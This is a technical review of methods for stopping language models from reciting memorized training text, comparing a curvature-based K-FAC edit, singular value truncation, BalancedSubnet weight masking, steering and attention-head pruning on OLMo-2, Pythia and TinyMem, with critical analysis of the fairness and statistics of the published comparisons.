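| Squared weight × activation eigenvalue | activations | 0.9 | 4 | the 3 |
| Curvature mass | activations and gradients | 0.1 | 2 | the 3 |
| Predicted rise in loss | activations and gradients | 0.45 | 1 | the 3 |

Activations alone may not be enough inside the network. *Beyond Variance* (2026), a paper on compression, argues that methods based only on activations don't account for how an error passes through later layers and affects the loss. Xu's result concerns the output matrix, which has no later layers, so it can't be used to answer this objection.

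The general warning that a small singular value doesn't mean a small effect on predictions also applies to MLP matrices, but the particular mechanism may not. An MLP's output passes through more layers before it reaches the vocabulary, and Xu didn't test earlier layers. The Pythia result is more direct evidence for MLPs, but it concerns perplexity, and none of these studies measured recitation.

One wrong token ends an exact recitation, so an edit that disturbs close choices between likely tokens could break many memorized passages without finding where the model stores them. Truncating small singular values might work partly for this reason. The main comparison by Merullo and colleagues doesn't include random truncation. Removing random singular directions from layer 21 until perplexity rose by the same amount would show how much of the effect depends on choosing the small ones.

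## What is BalancedSubnet, the baseline used in the comparison?

Merullo and colleagues used BalancedSubnet as their baseline. Sakarvadia and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 alongside Second Order Unlearning. BalancedSubnet searches for individual weights whose deletion makes the model stop reproducing a given list of passages but hardly affects its predictions on other text. It doesn't rank weights by curvature or singular value.

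### Learning which weights to delete

Every weight $\theta_i$ gets a score $s_i$, which starts at a random value. The developer chooses what fraction of the weights to delete. For each batch of text, the search temporarily zeroes that fraction of the weights, choosing those with the largest absolute scores. It then runs the model and uses the loss to adjust the scores. When the search ends, the weights with the largest absolute scores stay at zero and the rest keep their original values.

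The batches mix passages from the forget set $F$ with ordinary text from the retain set $R$. If the mask $m_i$ is 0 for a deleted weight and 1 for any other, the search tries to minimize

$$J = w\sum_{x \in R} L_{\theta \odot m}(x) \;-\; (1-w)\sum_{x \in F} L_{\theta \odot m}(x)$$

The minus sign rewards a higher loss on the forget set, and the constant $w$ determines how much the retain set counts. Merullo and colleagues set $w$ to 0.7 for OLMo-2. At that value, a deletion that raises the retain loss by 1 is worth making only if it raises the forget loss by more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

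Ordinary gradients are no help in adjusting the scores, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the same weights deleted and the loss unchanged. BalancedSubnet therefore uses a "straight-through estimator". It runs the model with the hard cut, but computes gradients as if $m_i$ fell steadily while the score rose. In the simplest case, with a positive score and a step size $\eta$, the update is

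$$\Delta s_i = \eta\,\theta_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial(\theta_i m_i)}$$

Apart from $\eta$, the right-hand side estimates how much deleting weight $i$ would lower $J$, so scores rise for weights whose deletion looks useful. The search can restore a weight it deleted earlier, because the weight's score keeps changing. Second Order Unlearning scores each weight only once, so it can't correct a bad choice.

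The forget loss has no upper limit, so worse predictions keep improving the search's score even after a passage is no more likely than unseen text. This may be why the edited OLMo-2 produced mostly nonsense when Merullo and colleagues prompted it with memorized passages.

### What the retain set adds

An earlier version, Subnet, trains the same kind of mask on the forget set alone. Suppose that deleting weight A would raise the forget loss by 5 and the retain loss by 4, while deleting weight B would raise the forget loss by 3 and the retain loss by 0.2. Subnet deletes A because that raises the forget loss more. With $w = 0.7$, deleting A raises $J$ by 1.3 and deleting B lowers it by 0.76, so BalancedSubnet deletes B.

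Sakarvadia and colleagues compared the two on TinyMem, their suite of small models with planted sequences. They built it because few open models come with a list of passages they are known to reproduce, and because experiments on large models are slow. TinyMem models have between 418,000 and 9.6 million weights. The arithmetic models learn number sequences, such as those generated by repeatedly multiplying by 7 and taking the remainder after division by 20,134. The language models learn from Wikipedia.

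They planted noise in 1,000 training sequences by randomly shifting some entries by one, so that 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 might become 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11, 14. To test for memorization, they prompted a model with the first 50 tokens of the correct sequence and checked whether it produced the next 50 with the planted errors. In the Wikipedia data, they repeated the noised sequences between 1 and 1,000 times. Backdoors, in which a trigger leads to one endlessly repeated token, are much easier to learn, and the models memorized all of them within five passes through the data.

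Planted errors make it clear what the model has memorized, since no general rule would produce them. They may also be easier to remove than real passages, which a model reproduces partly through its general knowledge of language.

The full comparison covered 17 methods. Three change the original training, three train the finished model further, and eleven delete neurons or weights. These are the results for the four-layer models, with the share of planted sequences recited followed by accuracy (arithmetic) or perplexity (Wikipedia):

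| Model and planted sequences | Unedited | Subnet | BalancedSubnet | Best fine-tuning recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, noise | 34.73%; 96.98% | 0.82%; 92.83% | 0.06%; 96.11% | 0%; 96.98% |
| Arithmetic, backdoor | 99.50%; 96.97% | 1.10%; 61.63% | 0%; 96.79% | 0%; 97.00% |
| Wikipedia, noise | 13.06%; 56.87 | 0%; 60.44 | 0%; 57.18 | 0%; 51.83 |
| Wikipedia, backdoor | 100%; 63.15 | 96.83%; 109.78 | 0%; 71.86 | 0%; 57.91 |

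The retain set made the biggest difference on backdoors. Subnet removed nearly all of them from the arithmetic model but lowered its accuracy by 35 points, while BalancedSubnet removed them all and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points. On the Wikipedia backdoors, BalancedSubnet was the only deletion method that worked, though it raised perplexity by nearly 9 points. The other ten methods left at least 93.5% of those backdoors in place.

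### Was fine-tuning better?

The recipe in the last column of the table does at least as well as BalancedSubnet in every row. It trains the model for five more passes on corrected versions of the planted sequences together with all the other training data. Sakarvadia and colleagues rejected it because it is slow. On the Wikipedia noise, it took 3,650 seconds, compared with 93 for BalancedSubnet. The gap was smaller on the Wikipedia backdoors (3,761 seconds against 918) and on the arithmetic models (about 26 seconds against 6).

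Fine-tuning on the corrected sequences alone took 3 to 6 seconds and also stopped all recitation, but it damaged the models more. Accuracy on the arithmetic models fell to 87.79% for noise and 77.62% for backdoors, and perplexity on the Wikipedia models rose to 74.83 and 79.93.

These times are for one run with the chosen settings. The search for BalancedSubnet's settings covered 72 combinations of deletion fraction, number of passes and $w$. At 93 seconds each, trying them all on the Wikipedia noise would take almost two hours, longer than one run of the slow fine-tuning recipe. So the speed advantage on small models is doubtful for a developer who still has to search for settings.

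It is much clearer for large models, where five passes over the original training data would take more compute than the original training. A short run on a sample of that data might be a good compromise, but Sakarvadia and colleagues did not try fine-tuning on their larger models.

### Results on Pythia

For each of the larger models, Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, Sakarvadia and colleagues used 505 passages that an earlier study by Ting-Yun Chang and colleagues had found the model could reproduce, at least approximately. In Sakarvadia and colleagues' stricter test, the model had to produce the next 40 tokens exactly when given a 32-token prompt. Before editing, the 2.8B model did this for 270 of its passages and the 6.9B model for 451.

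| Method | Recited, 2.8B | Perplexity, 2.8B | Recited, 6.9B | Perplexity, 6.9B | Seconds, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 53.47% | 21.98 | 89.31% | 19.46 | – |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.11% | 23.02 | 6.53% | 22.73 | 233 |
| Subnet | 9.90% | 30.08 | 3.17% | 29.41 | 415 |
| Greedy | 4.36% | 32.35 | 1.39% | 34.57 | 36,314 |
| Act | 8.91% | 27.90 | 7.13% | 25.53 | 21 |

Greedy repeatedly deletes the single weight with the largest gradient. Act deletes the neurons that respond most strongly to the memorized passages.

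BalancedSubnet left 46 of the 505 passages intact in the smaller model and 33 in the larger one. Several methods removed more but did much more damage to ordinary predictions, so whether BalancedSubnet is best depends on how one weighs removal against damage. Sakarvadia and colleagues added the percentage change in recitation to the percentage change in perplexity, so a lower total is better. On the 6.9B model, the totals are about −76 for BalancedSubnet, −61 for Act, −45 for Subnet and −21 for Greedy. A company under a court order to remove all 505 passages might still prefer Greedy, which left only 7.

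BalancedSubnet gave the best trade-off on TinyMem across different numbers of layers and amounts of training, and it also did well at earlier points in Pythia's training. Sakarvadia and colleagues credit six features of its design, including its use of gradients and its selection of individual weights rather than whole neurons. Only the comparison with Subnet isolates one of these features, because the other methods differ from BalancedSubnet in several ways. The published algorithm picks the top weights separately in each layer, which contradicts another supposed advantage, that the method ranks weights across the whole model.

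BalancedSubnet was also tested with more settings than the other methods. On Pythia, several simpler methods were tested with five or six settings, and Greedy with only one because it was so slow. More tuning might not have closed the gap, but the unequal tuning makes the size of BalancedSubnet's lead less certain.

On Pythia, BalancedSubnet and Subnet deleted roughly 2% to 10% of the weights, while most other weight-deletion methods deleted less than 0.01%. In the 6.9B model, at least 140 million weights were deleted to suppress 505 short passages. Sakarvadia and colleagues see the larger deletions as support for their design, since methods that deleted far less did worse. But the search objective doesn't favor deleting fewer weights, so many of the deleted weights may be unrelated to the passages, which makes the mask poor evidence of where the model stored them.

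### Was it still a strong baseline in 2026?

Merullo and colleagues called BalancedSubnet "state-of-the-art" in October 2025, which was a fair description for removing listed passages. The most direct challenge since then is *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026). Its method measures the activation along a chosen direction while the model generates text, and subtracts a correction whenever the measurement passes a threshold. Because the method doesn't change the weights, it only suppresses recitation, as an output filter does.

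On TinyMem, this steering method stopped all recitation of planted sequences. BalancedSubnet left at most 0.80% in the same tests, with arithmetic accuracy of about 92%, compared with 97% for steering. Steering gave lower perplexity than BalancedSubnet on the Wikipedia backdoors (63.17 against 71.86) but higher perplexity on the Wikipedia noise (63.13 against 57.14). Several newer methods did worse than BalancedSubnet on the backdoors. AlphaSteer and LUNAR, both from 2025, removed the backdoors from the Wikipedia model but raised perplexity to about 76.

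The result on Pythia 6.9B is hard to trust, though it looks far more damaging to BalancedSubnet. Zhang and colleagues report that BalancedSubnet left 86.73% of the passages intact, compared with 6.96% for steering. The original paper reported 6.53% for BalancedSubnet on the same model, with the same recitation rate and perplexity before editing. Zhang and colleagues don't give their BalancedSubnet settings, and they report the same running time as the original paper, 233.42 seconds, despite the very different outcome.

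The most likely explanation is a badly tuned run or a mistake in compiling the table. In the original figures, BalancedSubnet beats steering on both recitation and perplexity (22.73 against 29.15). In the original figures for the 2.8B model, steering does better on recitation and BalancedSubnet does better on perplexity.

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) cite the work on BalancedSubnet in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* but don't use it as a baseline. They compare their own weight edit with REVS, which lowers the rank of chosen tokens in the model's vocabulary scores, and with neuron deletion and activation steering. In their main tests, they remove one passage at a time and restore the original weights before the next. BalancedSubnet learns one mask for a whole list of passages, so it would have suited these tests poorly, and we can infer little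 about its quality from its omission.

### It needs the passages themselves

BalancedSubnet needs the text it is supposed to remove. It uses that text to decide about each weight separately, whereas the K-FAC edit used known passages only to choose a few settings.

This gives BalancedSubnet a lot of capacity to fit the listed passages individually. Specifying which 2% of 6.9 billion weights to delete takes up to about a billion bits, while the 40-token continuations of all 505 Pythia passages take about 315,000 bits uncompressed. The mask doesn't have to use this capacity, but $J$ has no term that rewards a general rule that would also stop the model from reciting other memorized text.

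The original experiments hardly tested whether BalancedSubnet suppresses memorized passages outside the list it is given. On the arithmetic backdoors, Sakarvadia and colleagues measured recitation on held-out sequences, but these shared the same trigger and repeated token as the rest, so disabling one response was enough to remove them all. For Pythia, they describe no separate set of memorized passages for testing the finished mask. Merullo and colleagues ran such a test on OLMo-2, where BalancedSubnet suppressed most of the unlisted passages from the training corpus but left most of the famous quotations intact.

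## What did the head-to-head comparison find, and was it fair?

Merullo and colleagues applied BalancedSubnet, the K-FAC edit and singular value truncation to the same two models, OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-2 1B. All three edits stopped nearly all recitation of memorized web text. BalancedSubnet left more than half of a set of famous quotations intact, while the other two edits disrupted most of them. Merullo and colleagues conclude that the curvature-based K-FAC edit works best at both model sizes. Their results are good evidence that this edit affects passages that were not listed for removal, but much weaker evidence that curvature is the reason.

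### Passages and scores

Each edit to the 7B model was tested on the 500 Dolma passages held out from training and tuning, and on 512 historical quotations. For the 1B model, 650 Dolma passages were split into 525 for training and 125 for testing. The paper gives the number of quotations for this model as 650 in one sentence and 664 in another.

The Dolma test uses 64-token prompts and 48-token continuations. One paragraph of the paper reverses the two lengths, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the published code. The quotations test covers only the last eight tokens.

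The scores use edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the model's output into the true continuation. An exact match has a distance of zero. A near match, which the paper calls "loose accuracy", has a distance of at most a quarter of the continuation's length, which allows 12 changes in 48 tokens or two in eight. The last score is the average distance divided by the length, so 0 is a perfect copy and a value near 1 means the two texts have almost nothing in common.

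The near-match score is useful because it catches memorized text that a model reproduces with small errors. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter novel, the K-FAC-edited 7B model added "London" after "Privet Drive" and then continued with the original wording. An exact-match test would count this as successful suppression.

The perplexity scores come from held-out text in Pile-10k, a sample of 10,000 documents from a public text collection called the Pile.

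| Model and edit | Perplexity | Exact: Dolma | Exact: quotes | Near: Dolma | Near: quotes | Distance: Dolma | Distance: quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 19.04 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 23.59 | 6.0% | 60.0% | 11.0% | 79.0% | 0.860 | 0.180 |
| 7B, K-FAC edit | 22.84 | 3.4% | 16.1% | 8.8% | 23.8% | 0.704 | 0.625 |
| 7B, truncation | 22.49 | 3.0% | 17.5% | 6.8% | 30.4% | 0.754 | 0.560 |
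| 1B, unedited | 23.19 | 98.46% | 98.5% | 99.38% | 98.95% | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 25.41 | 3.0% | 57.0% | 5.0% | 66.0% | 0.900 | 0.250 |
| 1B, K-FAC edit | 26.53 | 2.8% | 27.7% | 7.2% | 39.9% | 0.761 | 0.470 |
| 1B, truncation | 26.94 | 3.2% | 39.6% | 6.3% | 48.5% | 0.781 | 0.401 |

### Which gaps are real?

On the 7B model, the K-FAC edit and truncation are too close to separate. Their exact-match scores on the quotations differ by 1.4 points, or about seven quotations out of 512. The standard error of that difference is about 2.3 points if the two scores are independent. (Both edits faced the same quotations, so a paired test would be more precise, but it needs the result for each quotation, which the paper doesn't give.)

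On the 1B model, the K-FAC edit leads truncation by 11.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.6, so chance can't explain the gap. But the two edits may have changed different layers, and that could explain the gap instead of the choice between curvature and singular values. They did change different layers on the 7B model, and the paper doesn't list the layers for the 1B model.

The largest gap was on the quotations, where BalancedSubnet did worse than the other two edits. On the 7B model, it left 60.0% of them intact, compared with 16.1% for the K-FAC edit. BalancedSubnet also raised perplexity slightly more than the K-FAC edit did, so a gentler setting doesn't explain its poor result. On the 1B model, however, BalancedSubnet had the lowest perplexity of the three edits, so the abstract's claim that the K-FAC edit achieves lower perplexity than BalancedSubnet holds only for the 7B model.

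The edits hardly differ on the Dolma passages. The gap between BalancedSubnet's 6.0% and the K-FAC edit's 3.4% is 13 passages, or about two standard errors. On the 1B model, all three edits are within 0.4 percentage points of each other.

Some of the percentages don't fit the stated sample sizes. With 512 quotations, 82 intact ones make 16.0% and 83 make 16.2%, so a score of 16.1% is impossible. With 125 Dolma passages, each counts for 0.8%, so 2.8% is impossible too. The Dolma scores for the unedited 1B model, the K-FAC edit and truncation would all fit a test on the full 650 passages, which include the 525 used for training. If BalancedSubnet was also tested on all 650, its 3.0% would mostly measure how well it removed the passages it was trained to remove. These mismatches don't cast doubt on the large gap on the quotations, but they make the small differences even harder to interpret.

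### The image classifier

Merullo and colleagues also tried the K-FAC edit and truncation, but not BalancedSubnet, on an image classifier with 86 million weights. They had trained it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, after giving 10% of the training pictures random labels.

| Edit | Random labels reproduced | True labels recovered | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
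| Unedited | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Truncation | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| K-FAC edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

This comparison is cleaner than the one on language models because both edits changed the same two layers and left the same share of memorized labels. The K-FAC edit did better on both of the other scores. A classifier trained without random labels reached 77.2% accuracy on new pictures, so the K-FAC edit recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to the random labels.

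The random-label result is the paper's best evidence that curvature is a better guide than singular values. But forgetting a random label restores a correct answer that the network could already partly work out, whereas a recited passage has no correct answer to restore. None of the edits lowered perplexity in the language models.

### Training on web pages and testing on quotations

BalancedSubnet's forget set came from Dolma, and the paper's examples include many fragments of web templates and tutorials. The quotations test measured whether the same deletions also stopped the model from reciting a different kind of text. That is a reasonable test for a developer who wants to reduce recitation in general, but BalancedSubnet wasn't designed for this purpose.

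Its 60.0% therefore does not measure how well it removes quotations that are listed for removal. Sakarvadia and colleagues had found that it left 6.5% to 9.1% of the listed passages intact in two Pythia models. Nobody has published a test on OLMo-2 that puts half of the quotations in the forget set and tests on the other half.

Goodfire explains its choice of test by saying that BalancedSubnet is neither strictly targeted nor consistently general, because it damages some text outside the forget set and doesn't reliably suppress other memorized passages. The results on quotations support the second criticism.

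Goodfire's explainer says the Dolma test consisted of sequences that both methods "had been trained on", including BalancedSubnet's forget set, but the paper's appendix describes these passages as held out. If the explainer is right, the comparison's only evidence that BalancedSubnet suppresses passages outside its forget set is the 40% of quotations that it broke. The appendix is more detailed and probably more reliable, but the published code should also settle this question.

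The way the team chose settings may also have put BalancedSubnet at a disadvantage. The method learned its mask from the 500 listed passages, and the paper doesn't state which passages the team used to pick the best settings. If they used the forget set, the search would have favoured masks that fit the listed passages closely, whether or not those masks stopped the model from reciting other memorized text.

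### Eight tokens are easier to keep than 48

A short continuation is more likely to survive an edit than a long one. If each token has a 94% chance of being correct after an edit, independently of the others, a 48-token continuation survives 5% of the time and an eight-token ending 61% of the time. These figures are close to BalancedSubnet's 6.0% and 60.0%, so length alone could in principle explain its much worse result on the quotations.

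BalancedSubnet's errors don't follow this pattern. In a separate test with ordinary prompts, its output matched the original for only 4.6 tokens on average, whereas independent errors at the rate above would allow a run of about 15. It seems to break most Dolma passages almost immediately and leave a few intact. If so, the length of the continuation matters less. It was less abrupt on the quotations, where 19% of its outputs were near but not exact matches.

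The K-FAC edit's average run in that test was 6.6 tokens, slightly shorter than a quotation ending. Merullo and colleagues could measure the effect of length without making new edits by rescoring only the first eight tokens of the Dolma outputs.

Some of the quotations may also survive because the model can predict their short endings without having memorized them. This affects all three edits, so it can't explain the ranking, but it means the target for the quotations should be above 0%. Running the same test on equally polished sentences written after the training data was collected would give a rough target.

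### One setting for each method

Every method in the comparison can edit the model more or less strongly. The K-FAC edit can keep more or less of the curvature mass, and BalancedSubnet can delete more or fewer weights. Merullo and colleagues chose one setting for each method and matched perplexity "closely", so that no method could win simply by damaging the model more. This is much better than comparing recitation alone, but it doesn't show whether the ranking would change at a lower or higher perplexity.

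Two papers report different results for BalancedSubnet on Pythia 2.8B. Sakarvadia and colleagues reported that it left 9.11% of the 505 passages intact at a perplexity of 23.02. When Zhang and colleagues ran it, it left 5.94% intact at a perplexity of 31.52. The unedited model scored nearly the same in both papers. The second run left about 16 fewer passages intact but raised perplexity by another 8.5 points, so a rival method could look much better or worse depending on which run it was compared with.

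On OLMo-2, the best BalancedSubnet setting had a sparsity ratio of 0.0015, which presumably means it deleted 0.15% of the weights it was allowed to change. The search went up to 5%. Sakarvadia and colleagues had deleted 2% to 10% in Pythia. Deleting more weights might have stopped the model from reciting more quotations, or it might have ruined the model first.

Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, two small models that they had fine-tuned on arithmetic problems or dialogue. They varied the strength of each method and plotted the reduction in recitation against how well the model still predicted other text. On the arithmetic problems, their own steering method preserved these predictions best over the range of reductions it could reach, while another method reduced recitation further but harmed the predictions more. Testing each method at only one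 strength would have missed one of these results.

Merullo and colleagues already have much of what they need for such curves. They tested several thresholds for the K-FAC edit, five loss weights for BalancedSubnet, and other settings, but published only the best results.

### Perplexity and token rankings disagree

Perplexity favours the K-FAC edit over BalancedSubnet on the 7B model, but the paper's other measure of damage favours BalancedSubnet. This measure, nDCG@10, comes from the evaluation of search engines. At each position in ordinary text, it takes the edited model's ten most probable next tokens and checks which of them were also in the unedited model's top ten:

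$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{10} w_r\, m_r}{\sum_{r=1}^{10} w_r}, \qquad w_r = \frac{11-r}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

Here $m_r$ is 1 if the edited model's token at rank $r$ was in the unedited model's top ten, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_r$ falls from 10 for the first token to about 0.3 for the tenth. The final score is the average over 200,000 tokens of Pile-10k.

BalancedSubnet scored 0.97, while the K-FAC edit and truncation both scored 0.91. For scale, a model that replaced only its ninth and tenth choices at every position would score 0.97, one that replaced its last three would score 0.94, and one that replaced its last four would score 0.89. So all three edits keep most of the likely candidates, and BalancedSubnet keeps more than the other two.

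Merullo and colleagues wanted this score to capture the order of likely tokens, but their formula doesn't. An edited model that reversed the order of the top ten tokens would still score 1, because all ten would be on the original list. The score can therefore miss changes that alter a greedy continuation.

BalancedSubnet can have both better token lists and worse perplexity if its damage is concentrated at a few positions. For example, if an edit changes nothing at 98% of positions and raises the loss by 10 at the other 2%, the average loss rises by 0.2. That increases a perplexity of 19.0 to about 23.3, while nDCG@10 stays at 0.98 or higher. Those numbers are close to BalancedSubnet's. On this explanation, the K-FAC edit and truncation make smaller changes at many more positions.

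This is only a guess, but the loss at each position would confirm or refute it. It would also show whether BalancedSubnet's worst positions lie in memorized text that is also in Pile-10k. If they do, part of its perplexity increase comes from removing memorized text, as it was trained to do. On benchmarks, the K-FAC edit hurt arithmetic more than BalancedSubnet did, but BalancedSubnet did worse on several language tasks.

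### "Measure measure measure"

The paper shows ten randomly selected continuations of memorized Dolma passages from the 7B model. In seven, BalancedSubnet's output ended up repeating the word "measure" over and over. In the other three, a list of numbers and two Bible passages, the part shown was identical to the original. The K-FAC edit usually produced readable text that differed from the original, such as an invented ending for an Emily Dickinson poem.

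The repetition also appeared outside the memorized passages. The BalancedSubnet-edited model produced "down" when asked for the opposite of "up", and then repeated "measure". The 1B version often output strings of numbers instead.

BalancedSubnet gets full credit in the main table for output that repeats "measure", because such a string never matches the original and pushes the average distance toward 1. Its distance of 0.860 on Dolma, higher than the K-FAC edit's 0.704, is therefore not a sign of better forgetting. A model retrained without the passage would continue with plausible text, which would share some tokens with the original by chance. The K-FAC edit looks closer to the retrained model in this respect, although some of its overlap with the original could also be memorized text that survived.

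Merullo and colleagues attribute the nonsense output to BalancedSubnet's forget loss, which has no upper limit. Capping that loss at its level on similar unseen text might avoid the problem and do less harm to ordinary predictions. The nonsense output is therefore evidence against BalancedSubnet as published, but not necessarily against learned masks in general.

### Would other kinds of pruning work too?

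The comparison does not control for general damage to the model, which could be enough to disrupt long recitations. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) reports that pruning whole models, individual layers or attention layers reduced memorization, and that heavier pruning reduced it more. Pruning also raised perplexity, but by less when done in deeper layers.

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (October 2026) is the fullest test of another kind of pruning. It removes attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer that each gather information from earlier tokens. Like BalancedSubnet, its method learns what to switch off, but it does so without using any memorized passages. It is trained only to find heads that the model can lose without getting worse at predicting ordinary text.

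The search removed between 37% and 61% of the heads in three models when it used WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, as the ordinary text. The table shows how many known memorized sequences each model still recited, with a 32-token prompt and a 32-token continuation. The "random" columns show the average of five runs that removed the same number of heads at random.

| Model | Heads removed | Recited, unedited | Recited, chosen heads | Recited, random heads | Perplexity, unedited | Perplexity, chosen heads | Perplexity, random heads |
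|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 |

Removing the chosen heads stopped more than 80% of the recitation in every model, and perplexity on WikiText improved slightly. A second search used LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. This search chose fewer heads, and removing them stopped about 64% to 80% of the recitation with almost no change in LAMBADA accuracy. So an edit can suppress most recitation without using curvature, a list of passages or changes to the MLP layers.

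Pruning also affected memorized text far more than other text. In the unedited Pythia 2.8B, the gap between the two highest token scores averaged 8.79 on memorized sequences, which makes the first token about 6,600 times as probable as the second. Pruning reduced the gap to 3.60, or about 37 to 1. On other text, the gap fell only from 2.01 to 1.86.

Each pruned model was tested only on the benchmark whose text had guided its pruning, so the better perplexity may reflect adaptation to Wikipedia, with unmeasured losses on other text. The random-pruning counts for GPT-2 XL are identical in the WikiText and LAMBADA experiments, although the first removed 729 heads and the second 558. At least one set of counts was probably copied by mistake.

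Removing random heads from the Pythia models more than doubled perplexity and still left 22% to 24% of the sequences intact. The K-FAC edit left 3.4% of the Dolma passages intact and raised perplexity by 20%. The models, passages and edited parts all differ, but this is some evidence that the K-FAC edit does more than damage the model enough to disrupt fragile recall of memorized text.

A direct control would be random deletion that raises perplexity by the same amount, as already suggested for truncation. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) used a similar control for image generators. Steering generation along a chosen direction cut the share of copied images from 51.6% to 7.6%, while a change of the same size in a random direction cut it only to 50.8%. Xiao and colleagues likewise compared their low-curvature directions with other choices of the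 same dimension. The OLMo-2 comparison needs the same check, especially because truncation matched the K-FAC edit on the 7B model without using curvature.

### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

Nobody appears to have published an independent run of the three edits on OLMo-2, and *K-FAC Memorization Suppression* contains no measurements.

The closest thing to a replication is Bernstein and colleagues' work on small networks, which supports the basic effect in some layers. They didn't test truncation or BalancedSubnet, so their results can't confirm the ranking. They warn that the pattern they saw across layers "may change qualitatively in larger models".

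### What a fair comparison would contain

A fair comparison would score passages in the forget set separately from passages outside it. It would run BalancedSubnet with three different forget sets, one of web text, one of quotations and one mixing the two. It would then test each edit on new web text and new quotations, cut to the same length. To choose the settings for every method, it would use a third group of passages, separate from the forget set and the final test.

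A fairer comparison would run each method at several strengths and with several random seeds, and plot recitation against perplexity on text not used for tuning. It would also test random deletion from the same matrices, BalancedSubnet with a limit on the forget loss, and pruning of attention heads. Head pruning is more comparable to the K-FAC edit than BalancedSubnet is, because neither head pruning nor the K-FAC edit learns from a list of passages. Truncation and the K-FAC edit would change the same layers, as they did in the image classifier, so that they differed only in how they ranked components.

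The comparison would also need a target other than zero. For a small model, a team could train a second copy without the test passages and measure how often it produced their continuations, how far its text strayed from the originals, and how well it predicted everything else. The best edit would bring the original model's scores closest to that copy's. An edit that made the model answer every memorized prompt with "measure" would do badly.

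## What else does the model lose?

The K-FAC edit and BalancedSubnet left OLMo-2 7B with similar perplexity (22.84 and 23.59), but they damaged different abilities. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on adding two numbers or naming a company's chief executive, so a model can get much worse at either task with little change in perplexity.

Merullo and colleagues looked for such losses with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. These are some of the scores for the 7B model, in percent:

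| Benchmark | Unedited | BalancedSubnet | K-FAC edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school-level word problems) | 67.5 | 61.0 | 44.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia, from memory) | 78.0 | 76.6 | 64.8 |
| TriviaQA with the relevant Wikipedia page | 76.0 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| PopQA (facts, from memory) | 80.7 | 77.9 | 59.8 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 80.4 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (27 reasoning tasks) | 49.9 | 46.3 | 47.5 |

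The K-FAC edit lowered the model's GSM8K score by a third and its PopQA score by a quarter. BalancedSubnet lowered GSM8K by about a tenth and PopQA by 3%. The two TriviaQA rows show the contrast best. The K-FAC edit mostly hurt recall from memory, and the edited model could still find many of the answers in a text it was given. BalancedSubnet hardly affected recall but made the model worse at finding answers in the text.

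Scores on Relations, another factual benchmark, can't be used to compare the edits. The paper reports 74.855 for the unedited model, 64.390 for the K-FAC edit and 0.268 for BalancedSubnet. The last score seems to be on another scale. But as a fraction it would be 26.8%, a large loss for an edit that barely affected TriviaQA and PopQA, so it may be an error.

### The damage to reasoning

The two edits have similar averages on BIG-Bench Hard, but the individual tasks differ a lot:

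| Task | Unedited | BalancedSubnet | K-FAC edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 62.4 | 45.6 | 39.6 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 27.2 | 11.6 |
| Sports understanding | 84.0 | 66.4 | 83.2 |
| Hyperbaton (adjective order) | 77.2 | 58.8 | 72.8 |
| Word sorting | 13.6 | 0.4 | 13.6 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 75.6 | 81.2 |

Object counting and multistep arithmetic account for about 60% of the total drop in score from the K-FAC edit. On the other 25 tasks, the edited model lost only 1 point on average.

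BalancedSubnet lowered the model's score by 17.6 points on sports understanding, where the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and by 18.4 points on hyperbaton, where it picks which of two sentences has its adjectives in the right order. Guessing would score about 50% on either task, so the edit removed roughly half of the model's advantage over guessing on sports understanding and two thirds on hyperbaton.

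Some of this loss may come from garbled output rather than bad reasoning. The BalancedSubnet model sometimes repeated "measure" after ordinary prompts, and one stray word makes a word-sorting answer wrong. The outputs for these tasks would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't include them.

The K-FAC edit's gain on Boolean expressions is weak evidence that it improves logic. The scores are consistent with a test of 250 questions, on which the 4.8-point gain would be 12 questions, or about 1.3 standard errors if the two scores are independent. Merullo and colleagues also give an example of improved reasoning, but only one step in it improves. The problem is to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is False. Both models wrongly work out that "False or not (True)" is True. The unedited model then replaces the remaining "and" with "or" and answers True. The edited model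 keeps the "and" and answers False, which is correct despite the earlier mistake because anything joined to "False" by "and" is False.

### A sound argument with the wrong sum

The paper's GSM8K example is more convincing. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model correctly calculates 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse and sets up the right sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gives the total as 220. The unedited model writes the same steps and gets 260.

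Goodfire concludes from this and similar examples that the lower mathematics scores come largely from arithmetic errors. Results from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, support this. The K-FAC edit lowered the mathematics score from 23.4% to 15.8%, and scores in business and chemistry, where questions often involve calculation, fell by 5.7 and 4.2 points. The computer science score barely changed (26.1% to 26.3%).

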